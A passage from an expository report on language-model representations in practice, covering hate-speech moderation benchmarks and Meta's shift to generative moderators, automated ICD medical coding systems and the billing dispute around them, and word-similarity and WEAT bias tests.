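Linformer therefore had no definition of hate speech of its own. It computed representations, and how the rest of the system used them depended on the labels and cut-offs.

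As evidence of progress, Facebook reported that its systems had found 94.7% of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it, up from 24% in 2017. That percentage covers only posts the company removed. If its systems were first to find 95 of 100 hateful posts it removed, the figure would be 95% even if Facebook had missed another 900. The figure reflects how much Facebook relied on user reports, but it doesn't measure how much hate speech stayed up or how many harmless posts came down.

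### Meta's move to generative models

In March 2026, Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules over the next few years, once they consistently did better than its current methods (Meta, 2026). It would rely less on outside contractors, but people would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts. In early tests, the new systems caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The announcement also gives results for scams and impersonation, but none for hate speech.

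凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) summarises in Chinese a Financial Times report that, by June, large language models had replaced about half of Meta's human review requests that year. The newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter. The summary adds that human reviewers usually handle appeals. The figure doesn't cover all moderation decisions, because automated systems were already dealing with many posts before a person saw them.

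Accounts differ on how much content review Meta plans to hand to AI next. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, wrote that Meta was aiming for AI to handle 90% of review tasks by the end of the year. The Chinese summary and The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) both limit the figure to certain kinds of content. The narrower version is probably right, since two separate summaries of the same report include the limit.

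According to RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026), Meta first used Google's Gemini for this work and then switched to its own model, which it trained on human moderators' decisions. A generative model can therefore learn from labels as well as read a policy, and it can pick up the moderators' mistakes along with their judgement. As Meta employs fewer moderators, it will have fewer new human decisions for training and checking the model.

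In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the new arrangement was a mess. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises their complaints that the systems often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removed posts that broke no rule, and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. These accounts come from unnamed insiders and include no counts, so they can't show how common the errors are. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people, on average, and found 10% more actual violations.

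Both sides could be right. Suppose that 90% of the human reviewers' mistakes in Meta's tests were on English posts. If the new systems made 20% fewer mistakes than people in English and 50% more in other languages, they would still make 13% fewer overall (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87). These numbers are invented, but Meta's statement doesn't break the results down by language or type of violation, so a similar pattern can't be ruled out.

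The statement also omits the reviewers' error rate. If reviewers get 10 posts in 100 wrong, 13% fewer mistakes means 8.7, and if they get 2 wrong, it means 1.74. Meta does not say who decided which answers were correct, whether people and models judged the same posts, or how many violations both missed. It is also unclear whether "mistakes" includes harmless posts wrongly removed as well as violations wrongly left up. Meta may well have this information, since a company would need it to choose between its staff and a model, but outsiders can't judge hate-speech moderation from the two percentages.

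### What HateCheck found

Outside researchers can't test Meta's system directly, so most of the controlled evidence comes from public models and commercial services. HateCheck is a set of 3,728 short English texts, which Röttger and colleagues wrote after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 staff at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. The texts are divided into 29 tests, each for one kind of content. Eighteen tests contain hateful texts, such as threats or slurs with altered spelling, and eleven contain harmless texts that resemble hateful ones. Many texts come from templates that the researchers filled in with the names of seven groups in turn, so that only the name changes.

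They fine-tuned BERT on two public datasets, Davidson's and a larger one that Antigoni Maria Founta and colleagues published in 2018, and also tested two commercial products, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table gives the percentage of texts each system classified correctly.

| Texts | BERT, Davidson data | BERT, Founta data | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful texts | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
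| All harmless texts | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| Negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Posts that quote hate to condemn it | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Template texts about women | 34.9 | 52.3 | 80.5 | 23.0 |
| Template texts about disabled people | 71.0 | 37.1 | 79.8 | 23.0 |

SiftNinja did well on negated hate only because it classified nearly everything as harmless. The other three were highly sensitive to hostile phrases and often failed to account for words that reversed their meaning. A likely cause is that the training data contained few posts with negated hate, and Röttger and colleagues suggest adding more. Separate encoding, which explained the search models' trouble with negation, can't be the cause because BERT processes the whole post at once.

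The two BERT columns are especially relevant to the 2022 complaint. Both classifiers began as the same public model, yet one got 71% of the texts about disabled people right and the other 37%. On texts about women, the order is reversed. The difference came from fine-tuning, so a test of the public model's representations could not have predicted it. A test of the two encoders after fine-tuning might have predicted it.

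In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four recent generative models on HateCheck in September 2026. All four had a balanced accuracy above 0.95, far better than the systems of 2020. But HateCheck has been public for years, so its texts may have been in the models' training data. The example of the million posts also shows that such scores are a poor guide to what happens on a platform.

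Wang and Song looked for errors that appeared when they changed only the group a text was about. They used 421 templates, 325 of them hateful, and compared each model's error rate for one group with its average for the other six on the same templates. Tencent's Hy4 Preview missed hateful texts about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same texts about the other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash, while MiniMax M3.1 Flash missed only two hateful texts about women.

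The models also had to explain their answers. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed hate against women, it called the text personal dislike, said it was aimed at an individual, or denied that it targeted a group, but cited protected status for at least one other group substituted into the same sentence. These explanations may not reflect what happened inside the model, but they show that it stated different standards for the same words.

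Adding HateCheck's own definition to the prompt did not close the gap, although the definition names sex as a protected characteristic. With the definition added, one model also missed more hate against immigrants, whom the definition does not name. This fits what Chance and Chang found with reclaimed slurs. A written definition gives staff some control over a generative model, but they can't assume that the model will apply every line of it.

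### Dialect and the names of groups

The best-known evidence on dialect comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), by Maarten Sap and colleagues. They used a statistical model to estimate how likely each tweet in several datasets was to be in African American English, and found that tweets with higher estimates were more likely to have been labelled toxic. The classifiers they trained on this data were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The classifier trained on Davidson's data labelled almost half of the inoffensive tweets in the dialect as offensive.

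Sap and colleagues also ran an experiment on the labelling. Annotators told a tweet's likely dialect, or its author's likely race, were significantly less likely to call it offensive than annotators who saw only the text. At least part of the bias was therefore in the labels before any model learned from them. A classifier that matched those labels perfectly would have reproduced that bias and still scored well on held-out test data from the same annotators.

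These classifiers are now outdated, but a weaker form of the problem has persisted in generative models. Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks Matters*, tested whether signs of a speaker's linguistic identity changed how a model classified a text. The classification sometimes changed, at rates that varied by ethnicity, and it changed less often in larger models.

Naming a group can also raise a text's hate score, even when the text praises that group. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested detectors on samples about gay people. Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful samples but wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, including one that began "Gay people are awesome", so only about 15% of its flags were right. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial services, found that mentions of most minority groups got higher hate scores than mentions of majority groups,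 although some of the effects were small. The differences were larger on harmless sentences than on hateful ones. OpenAI's service was the least biased.

These errors are the opposite of the ones Wang and Song found for women. A platform that raised its cut-off to protect harmless posts about gay people could miss more hate aimed at women, so a single cut-off is unlikely to fix both problems.

### Seven systems on the same sentences

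Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, measured how much moderation results depend on the choice of system. They built more than 1.3 million English sentences. Each hateful sentence combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and one of 55 hostile phrases, sometimes followed by a call to action. The other sentences were positive or neutral. They ran the sentences through moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, four general-purpose models with a standard prompt, and Perspective.

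On hateful sentences, the average score ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's service. When the target was "woke people", it ranged from 0.417 for OpenAI's service to 0.943 for Mistral's. For 98 of the 125 groups, the seven systems' scores had a standard deviation above 0.2, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1.

The scores don't share a scale, so these gaps don't directly measure disagreement about what to remove. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the results that OpenAI's service flags texts above about 0.40 and Mistral's above 0.629. Only OpenAI's service would flag a text that scored 0.5 on both, but both services would flag a text that scored 0.45 on OpenAI's and 0.65 on Mistral's.

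The positive sentences give clearer evidence. Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan and for white nationalists, while OpenAI's gave 0.03 and 0.02. No plausible cut-off would make the two services agree on these sentences. Positive sentences containing slurs for Black people scored between 0.855 and 0.998 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and between 0.018 and 0.142 with OpenAI's service.

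Which system is right depends on the policy. A platform that bans praise for hate groups would want the higher score, and one that bans only attacks on protected groups would want the lower one. Fasching and Lelkes gave the general-purpose models no definition of hate speech, to see how the models would classify it by default. Developers have since replaced most of these models, and the constructed test sentences are simpler than real posts. The results still give a platform good reason to test a new system on its own policy before switching, even if both systems have good overall scores.

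### Other languages and coded speech

Most of this evidence is in English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages, and *SEAHateCheck* (2026) extended them to Southeast Asian languages that have little training data. Models in the later study made the same errors that HateCheck had found in English models in 2020: they routinely mishandled harmless posts that answered or condemned hate, and did poorly when a sentence explicitly negated a hateful statement. Fine-tuning raised the scores for posts condemning hate in Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese, Malay and Singlish, but for several families of models those scores often stayed below chance.

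Meta wrote in March that its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. That figure measures language coverage, not the error rate in any of those languages. The Southeast Asian results don't come from Meta's models, but they make the employees' complaints about languages other than English more plausible.

Some hateful posts contain no hostile words. CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, an October 2026 comment to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes an AI-generated Instagram video of Adolf Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz. The on-screen text reads "- 6 million" followed by a juice-box emoji, which stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A model given only the text receives just a number and a drink emoji. CyberWell campaigns against online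 antisemitism and wants stricter enforcement. One post can't show how often Meta's systems miss such codes.

Generative models should have an advantage here because staff could explain a new code in a prompt on the day they discover it, while a fine-tuned classifier would need new labelled examples. Meta says its new systems can adapt quickly to code words, slang and the meanings of emoji. But nearly all posts with a juice box emoji are about juice, so a model that learned the code without learning to consider the rest of the post would flag mostly harmless posts.

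## Medical coding from clinical note to billing code

A medical coding system has to pick a list of codes for each hospital stay, whereas a moderation system makes one decision about each post. The coding system usually picks no more than about 20 codes from tens of thousands. In the United States the codes help determine how much an insurer pays the hospital, so both sides have a financial interest in which codes count as correct. The correct codes are often unclear even to professionals. Salian cites studies in which human coders agreed with each other less than two-thirds of the time in key scenarios.

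### What the codes are and what depends on them

The World Health Organization developed the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The American version for diagnoses, ICD-10-CM, has over 70,000 codes. For example, E11.9 is type 2 diabetes without complications, and V03.10XA is a pedestrian hit by a pickup truck. A separate American list covers hospital procedures, and Salian's total of more than 150,000 codes appears to include it. Doctors bill for procedures with another code set, Current Procedural Terminology (CPT).

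The diagnosis codes form a tree, but coders can't simply work down it from the top, because the same condition can appear in several chapters. *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of sepsis, which appears 39 times. A coder looks up "sepsis" in an alphabetical index, where sepsis from anthrax leads to A22.7 and sepsis after a procedure leads to T81.44. The coder then checks the tree for a more specific code and applies the official guidelines, which are 115 pages long. An inpatient case takes a professional about half an hour on average.

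American insurers mostly pay for inpatient care by diagnosis-related group (DRG), a category that sets the price of the whole stay. BCBSA's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* explains that secondary diagnoses can move a stay into a higher-paying tier, which is meant to cover the extra care a complicated patient needs. For example, a hospital that admits someone for a stroke may receive more if it also records kidney disease.

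Researchers and health agencies also use diagnosis codes, often to adjust for how sick patients were when comparing hospitals. Talby (2026), in *Risk scores built on diagnosis codes alone stopped predicting death*, describes a ten-year study of 1,596 veterans. When researchers computed a standard illness score from doctors' notes, death rates rose from 41% among patients who scored 0 to 83% among those who scored 3 or more. When they used the list of diagnoses in each patient's electronic record, the rates were 55% and 58%, and the score did not predict death. These lists differ from billing codes, but both are used to compare hospitals.

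### Scoring a wrong answer

This clinical note is invented: "Woman, 58, admitted with pneumonia. Type 2 diabetes and high blood pressure, both monitored daily. No evidence of heart failure. Mother had breast cancer; mammogram arranged." The table compares the correct codes with the output of an imaginary system that ignores the words "no" and "mother".

| In the note | Right code | System's output |
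|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | J18.9 | J18.9 |
| Type 2 diabetes | E11.9 | E11.9 |
| High blood pressure | I10 | I10 |
| No evidence of heart failure | none | I50.9 (heart failure) |
| Mother had breast cancer | Z80.3 (family history of breast cancer) | C50.919 (breast cancer) |

Coders should record only conditions that affected the patient's care. The family history qualifies because it led to a mammogram.

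The system produced five codes, and three of them are among the four right ones. Precision is the share of its codes that are right, and recall is the share of the right codes that it found. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either of them is low:

precision = 3/5 = 0.60

recall = 3/4 = 0.75

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.90/1.35 = 0.67

Under exact match, a stricter measure, a system gets credit only if the whole list is right, so here it scores zero. Even a good system will rarely get a long list entirely right. If it had a 90% chance of being right about each of 15 codes, and its errors were independent, it would get all 15 right only 21% of the time.

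F1 counts all mistakes equally. A false code for a trivial condition would lower the score as much as the false cancer diagnosis, which could stay on this patient's record for years. F1 also doesn't measure how much each mistake raises or lowers the bill.

### Why rare codes make averages misleading

Researchers average F1 over many notes in two ways. Micro-F1 pools every right and wrong code in the test set and computes one score. Macro-F1 averages the scores for each code, so a code that appears twice counts as much as one that appears 2,000 times.

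Suppose a test set contains one common code 100 times and nine rare codes once each. A system assigns the common code correctly all 100 times and never assigns the rare ones. It has 100 correct codes, no false ones and nine missed ones, which gives a micro-F1 of 200/209, or 0.96. Its macro-F1 is only 0.10, because that is the average of an F1 of 1 for the common code and 0 for each of the nine rare codes.

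Real datasets are skewed in the same way. Most research uses MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, which contain discharge summaries from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Many studies report results only for the 50 most frequent codes, which avoids the hardest part of the task.

The codes used to score models on these collections are also imperfect. Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard*, estimated that the most frequent codes in MIMIC-III were under-coded by up to 35%. If a model finds a real condition that the hospital's coder left out, the scoring program counts the model's code as an error.

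### Encoders with one attention pattern per code

CAML, a design that James Mullenbach and colleagues published in 2018, makes a separate yes-or-no decision about each code. The model first computes a vector hₙ for each token in the note. Each code has its own learned vectors u and w and a learned number b. The model uses them in three steps:

aₙ = exp(u·hₙ) / (exp(u·h₁) + … + exp(u·h_N))

v = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + a_N h_N

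p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·v + b)))

The first step gives each of the N tokens a weight, with the largest weights on the tokens that best match the code's vector u. The second step takes the weighted average of the token vectors, and the third turns that average into a score between 0 and 1. The system assigns the code if the score is above a cut-off.

In the invented note, the pattern for heart failure would probably put most of its weight on the words "heart failure". A low score then depends largely on the vectors for those two words reflecting the "no evidence of" before them. Static vectors couldn't reflect it, so this design depends directly on the quality of contextual representations, the subject of the 2022 complaint.

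CAML computes its token vectors with an older kind of network that combines each word with a few neighbours. PLM-ICD, which Chao-Wei Huang and colleagues published in 2022, instead uses a version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, trained on biomedical text. Like CAML, it has separate attention weights for each code, but it computes them slightly differently.

This design has trouble with rare codes because it has to learn each code's vectors from examples of that code. If a code has only three training examples, its vectors will be poor, and if it has none, the system can't assign it. Motzfeldt and colleagues estimate that most earlier systems covered only about 10% of the 70,000 codes.

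In *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV*, Edin, Junge and colleagues (2023) reran the leading models of this type under identical conditions. Several had scored too low in earlier comparisons because of poor settings or a poor split between training and test data. Earlier researchers had also miscalculated macro-F1, and correcting the calculation doubled it. All the models performed poorly on rare codes, while the length of a note made almost no difference. The leaderboard *Medical Code Prediction On Mimic Iv Icd 10* lists their results for PLM-ICD, which had a micro-F1 of 0.585, a macro-F1 of 0.211 and an exact match rate of 0.4%, meaning it got the full list of codes right for about one patient in 250.

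Wolfe and Caliskan's example of medical coding is Fathom, a San Francisco startup founded in 2016 that used Nvidia's version of BERT. They took it from a 2019 article by Salian, who describes the task as a mixture of labelling and producing a sequence, since the codes have to be in the right order for billing. Fathom worked with several of the largest coding operations in the US, which together handled more than 200 million patient encounters a year. Salian reports that Fathom's tools could cut human coding time by up to 90%, but gives no error rate and doesn't explain how the BERT vectors led to a code. People would still do some of the coding, and the company said the tools let them concentrate on complex cases.

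### Asking a generative model for the codes

A generative model can read the note and write the codes as text. It doesn't need a separate vector for each code, so in principle it can assign any code, but it can also write codes that don't exist.

Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, tested how well models recalled billing codes from their official descriptions. The test covered every code that the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York had used in a year. The best model, GPT-4, got 33.9% of 15,950 ICD-10-CM codes and 49.8% of 3,673 CPT codes exactly right. Llama 2 got less than 3% of either. The models did better on common codes, and some of their wrong answers were not real codes. For nearly every model, the most common wrong CPT code was the one for a urine test for porphyrins, and the researchers could not explain why.

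The experiment tested 2023 models on their memory for thousands of arbitrary strings, which a lookup table can supply. The models never saw a patient's note, yet these results are often quoted as evidence that language models can't do medical coding.

The study also tested, on a small scale, whether vectors capture meaning. Two physicians rated how close the wrong codes were in meaning to the right ones, and the researchers compared these ratings with three automatic similarity scores, one of them the cosine between vectors for medical concepts. None of the three scores matched the physicians' ratings well. The physicians agreed only moderately with each other, which limits how well any automatic score could have done. The vectors came from a separate tool, not the models under test, so the result casts doubt on that way of measuring similarity but is not evidence about GPT-4's representations.

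Fine-tuning greatly improves small generative models. In *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion weights. With prompts alone, its best micro-F1 on the full set of MIMIC-IV codes was 0.030, partly because it wrote invalid codes or ignored the required format. Training on notes paired with their correct codes raised the score to 0.520.

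The researchers then added reinforcement learning. For each note, the model wrote several lists of codes, a program computed the F1 of each, and training made the model more likely to write lists that scored above average. This brought micro-F1 to 0.586, just below PLM-ICD's 0.596. Macro-F1 was 0.206, compared with 0.237 for PLM-ICD, even though Wang and colleagues had already removed codes with fewer than ten training examples. PLM-ICD scores every code on its list, whereas a generative model has to generate rare codes itself.

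*Beyond ICD Codes* (2026) later had a different 4-billion-weight model write "semantic IDs" instead of raw codes. This raised its micro-F1 on MIMIC-IV from 0.571 to 0.589, but its macro-F1 only from 0.107 to 0.120.

*Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) reports a higher score, but on easier material. Fine-tuning raised the F1 of Llama 3-70B for exact ICD-10 codes from 0.180 to 0.704. Training and testing both used synthetic notes, which protect patients' privacy but probably leave out much of the messiness of real ones.

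### Searching for candidates and checking them

Some recent systems copy the procedure of human coders, who look codes up rather than work from memory. In Motzfeldt and colleagues' system, a generative model first copies out the passages of the note that might justify a code. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector and finds the ten nearest terms in the alphabetical index. The generative model picks the best terms, checks the resulting codes against the guidelines and the note, and then resolves conflicts between codes. During the check, the model could reject the heart failure code in the invented note, because it can reread the "no" alongside the candidate code.

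The search step has the same weakness as dense retrieval in web search. If the vector for a doctor's phrase is far from the vector for the right index term, the search doesn't pass the right code to the later steps.

Motzfeldt and colleagues tested the system on charts in which human annotators had linked every code to the words that supported it. When it chose from about 1,000 codes, its largest version scored 0.43 on micro-F1 and 0.28 on macro-F1, compared with 0.48 and 0.25 for PLM-ICD. A smaller version's micro-F1 fell from 0.38 to 0.32 when it chose from all 70,000 codes. Both PLM-ICD and the new system got the full set of codes exactly right on about 2% of charts. The researchers, most of whom worked for the medical AI company Corti, concluded that no existing approach was ready to replace human coders.

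In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026) later tested this system with newer models, under the name CodeSeeker. They compared it with PLM-ICD and with an agent, a generative model that decides when to search the index, open a code's full entry or read the guidelines. They used 150 MIMIC-IV notes, chosen so that rare codes would be well represented, and another 153 notes involving injuries.

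Injuries are hard to code because one event needs several codes. If a pickup truck hits a pedestrian and breaks her arm, the coder needs a code for the fracture, V03.10XA for the collision and a third code for the place where it happened. The guidelines call for the place code, but the note may contain little that would remind the coder to add it. The table gives micro-F1 for rare codes, which occur up to 100 times in the training data, and for common codes, which occur more than 1,000 times. Both generative systems used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

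| System | All types, rare | All types, common | Injuries, rare | Injuries, common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 0.227 | 0.656 | 0.256 | 0.435 |
| CodeSeeker | 0.560 | 0.607 | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| Agent with search tools | 0.354 | 0.577 | 0.276 | 0.280 |

No system is best in every column. CodeSeeker scores more than twice as high as PLM-ICD on rare codes, but it fails almost completely on injuries because its fixed sequence of steps doesn't bring up the codes for where and how an injury happened. A hospital that looked only at the first two columns might reasonably choose CodeSeeker and then find it useless in the emergency department.

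Yock and colleagues prevented the agent from inventing codes by letting it submit only codes that one of its searches had returned. The remaining errors were mostly real codes that didn't belong on the patient's list. Depending on the model, the agent had looked up the full entry for between 74% and 95% of its wrong codes before submitting them. Between 66% and 86% of the injury codes it missed had never appeared in its search results.

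Opus 4.6 scored much lower without the tools, at 0.182 on rare codes and 0.050 on common injury codes. Newer models may do better. PLM-ICD's lead on common codes could also shrink at other hospitals, because the notes all come from one hospital's collection, whose coding habits PLM-ICD had learned in training.

### What hospitals use in 2026

Companies now sell coding software that they describe as autonomous, meaning it can code a case without a human coder. In October 2026, AKASA announced what it called the first autonomous AI platform for coding and documentation (AKASA, 2026). *AKASA Launches Autonomous Mid-Cycle AI for Inpatient Coding and CDI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the platform handles inpatient coding in under 90 seconds. The article also cites $180 billion in hospital revenue, which appears to be the total revenue of the hospitals involved, not the value of the bills that the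 software codes without a human.

Other products cover different parts of the work. Arintra raised $25 million in August for autonomous coding software that connects to Epic's patient records (Pennic, 2026, *Arintra Secures $25M to Scale GenAI Autonomous Medical Coding*). Oracle Health added automated coding of doctors' fees in the US the same month (Pennic, 2026, *Oracle Health Launches Automated Coding, Dictation, and AI Chart Review*). *Abridge expands into mid-revenue cycle* (Cass, 2026) describes a tool that coding teams use to review a case before the hospital sends the bill.

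It is unclear how many bills go out without a human coder checking them. In January, the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a nonprofit that evaluates health technology, held a workshop for hospitals, insurers and software companies. Its report, *Administrative AI* (2026), calls AI scribes and automated coding tools standard across health systems, but people may still check the tools' output. The American Hospital Association wrote in August that human validation "remains essential" to coding. Vendors have reason to emphasise autonomy and hospital groups to emphasise human control, so their descriptions don't settle how much checking takes place.

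Scribes make it harder to tell how coding software affects bills. A scribe listens to the appointment and drafts the doctor's note. If the note mentions more conditions than the doctor would have typed, the bill can rise even if the same person codes the note the same way as before.

### The dispute over billing

In March 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents a large group of American insurers, published a study of acute anemia from blood loss among maternity patients. Its analysts used claims from tens of thousands of admissions over the three years to March 2025, according to Becker's *BCBS study*. The diagnosis became much more common at some hospitals. But at those with the biggest increases, the share of patients who received transfusions did not rise significantly, according to DHInsights.

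BCBSA's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* put the added cost of these maternity stays at $22 million in one year. It also estimated that more aggressive, AI-enabled coding might account for $663 million of inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending nationwide. Together, these amounts are about a hundred times the maternity figure, and they depend on much broader assumptions about the cause.

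In September, a second BCBSA analysis attributed $942 million in extra costs to more complex coding, according to LaPointe's *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026). The figure covers 2023 to 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add…* (2026). About 70% came from secondary diagnoses that moved claims into higher-paying categories. BCBSA argued that software can easily find such diagnoses because a single laboratory value can be enough to support one. It again reported no matching change in care.

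The American Hospital Association replied that the analysis lacked context. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) had already set out the hospitals' case and called the claims about AI unsubstantiated. It says that the population is ageing and simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics, so the patients who remain in hospital are sicker on average. A standard index of hospital case complexity rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024. Coding rules also changed. The fact sheet also accuses insurers of hypocrisy, citing a federal advisory commission's finding that exaggerated coding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to private Medicare plans. That finding is relevant to the insurers' credibility, but it doesn't show whether hospitals' codes are accurate.

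The companies that make the tools gave LaPointe another explanation, that doctors had under-documented their patients' conditions for years and the software was correcting this. A provider expert quoted by HFMA (2026) made the same argument about the March study.

The transfusion figures are evidence against the idea that patients simply became sicker, at least for this kind of anemia, but they can't be used to tell better records from false ones. A patient may really have mild anemia that needs only monitoring or iron, and a study that looks for transfusions would miss that care. The MIMIC answer key has the same problem. When the model assigns a code that the human coder left out, the model may be wrong or the person may have missed it, and someone has to read the chart to find out which.

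The evidence that AI caused the increase is weaker than the evidence that coding changed. BCBSA points out that complex coding rose while hospitals were adopting the tools, but DHInsights calls the suggested connection "not definitive". Insurers at the PHTI workshop said that coding intensity rose as soon as hospitals activated AI tools, but the report doesn't give data for that claim. A better study would compare the change in coding at hospitals that switched on a particular tool with the change at similar hospitals that didn't. Coders who didn't know whether the tool had been used would also review a sample of charts.

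PHTI cites one before-and-after result, from a group of hospitals that introduced an AI scribe. Afterward, visits by established patients at the second-highest billing level rose by 7% and those at the highest level by 5%. Average revenue rose by $1,004 per provider per month. The figures come from a report on the financial return from Suki's scribe, where higher revenue is a selling point, and they don't show whether the extra billing was justified.

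PHTI argues that even accurate coding could raise costs, because insurers set payment rates when doctors recorded fewer of their patients' conditions, and fuller records mean higher bills for the same care. If that is right, even a coding model with perfect precision and recall could raise costs, and the remedy would be to change those rates.

Software design can also affect the bill without changing the model's representations. In a system like PLM-ICD, lowering the cut-off for assigning a code adds codes. Researchers usually choose the cut-off that gives the highest micro-F1, but a vendor could choose a lower one to miss fewer billable conditions and accept more false codes. A test of the encoder's vectors would give the same result at either cut-off.

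Some insurers have responded by automatically paying for a cheaper level of care than the hospital billed. The American Hospital Association complains that insurers often do this without reading the medical records. PHTI warns that across-the-board cuts could hurt providers that never bought AI tools, which tend to be smaller, rural or independent, because they would lose revenue without having gained from the extra coding.

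## Testing word meanings inside a model against human ratings

Researchers can seldom tell from a wrong result in a search, moderation or coding system whether a vector caused the error, so they also examine the vectors directly, usually by comparing them with human ratings of words. They used this method before contextual representations existed. Wolfe and Caliskan built most of their 2022 test, the Valence-Assessing Semantics Test (VAST), from parts of earlier tests, and it shares some of their weaknesses.

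### Lists of word pairs

WordSim-353 is a 2001 set of 353 word pairs that people scored for similarity from 0 to 10. However, the instructions described a 10 as "VERY closely related" and told raters to count opposites as similar. Coffee and cup therefore scored 6.8, higher than car and train, although a cup has little in common with a drink.

In *SimLex-999*, Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) tried to separate similarity from association. They recruited 500 Americans online and explained that a car and a tyre are related but not similar. At least 36 people rated each pair in the final list. The average correlation between two raters was 0.67, compared with 0.61 for WordSim-353.

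A model can exceed these human figures and still match the average rating less closely than a single person does. One earlier model had reached 0.71 on WordSim-353, where the human figure is 0.61, but its score compares it with the average of all the raters, which is steadier than any one person's ratings. Hill and colleagues calculated that a single rater's correlation with the average of the others is about 0.76, so the model was still slightly behind.

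The more suitable list depends on the use. Hill and colleagues suggest that association helps with sorting texts by topic, while similarity matters more for building dictionaries and translation. A search engine might benefit from placing "coffee" near "cup". Medical coding software needs similarity, because a drug and the disease it treats are closely associated but only the disease is a diagnosis.

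Neither list puts words in sentences. Hill and colleagues deliberately left context out because they thought that listing a word's senses would be too subjective and require many more ratings, and that the second word in a pair usually makes the sense of the first clear. Omitting context was reasonable for the static vectors of the time.

### Association tests

Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, adapted a method from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, people pair words as fast as they can. They are quicker to pair flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than the other way round. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses cosine similarity in place of reaction time. For each word w, a program computes

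s(w) = average cosine of w with the pleasant words − average cosine of w with the unpleasant words

It then compares the two groups of target words:

effect size = (average s of the flowers − average s of the insects) / standard deviation of s over all the flowers and insects

Each list has 25 words, with "sunrise" and "honest" among the pleasant ones and "filth" and "divorce" among the unpleasant ones. The researchers used GloVe, a set of static word vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. Flowers were closer to the pleasant words than insects were, with an effect size of 1.50 out of a maximum of 2. European American names were closer to the pleasant words than African American names were (1.41). Female names were closer to family words and male names to career words (1.81).

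To test whether chance could explain a result, the program repeatedly shuffles the target words into two new groups of equal size and counts how often the difference is as large as the real one. For flowers and insects, the probability that a random split would produce such a large difference was below one in ten million.

The original experiment with people found an effect size of 1.35 for flowers and insects. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn that the "subjects" in their own test are words, so its standard deviation describes variation among words, not people. Comparing the effect sizes therefore doesn't show that GloVe's vectors are more biased against insects than people are.

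A second version of the test scores one word at a time:

d(w) = (average cosine with pleasant words − average cosine with unpleasant words) / standard deviation of all those cosines

Suppose there are only two pleasant and two unpleasant words. The word being tested has cosines of 0.6 and 0.5 with the pleasant ones and 0.2 and 0.1 with the unpleasant ones. The averages are 0.55 and 0.15, so the numerator is their difference, 0.40. The four cosines average 0.35, and their squared distances from that average add up to 0.17. Dividing by three, one less than the number of cosines, and taking the square root gives a sample standard deviation of 0.238. The effect size is 0.40/0.238, or about 1.7. The highest possible value is 1.73 with these four words and 1.98 with 25 words on each side.

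Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. If the four cosines were 0.9906, 0.9905, 0.9902 and 0.9901, the effect size would still be 1.7. The score therefore reflects how consistently a word lies closer to one list than to the other, however small the differences are.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also scored 50 occupations using female and male words as the attributes, instead of pleasant and unpleasant ones. The scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in US labour statistics. The same calculation can therefore pick up a fact about the world or a prejudice, and the researcher has to decide which.

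### ValNorm and ratings of pleasantness

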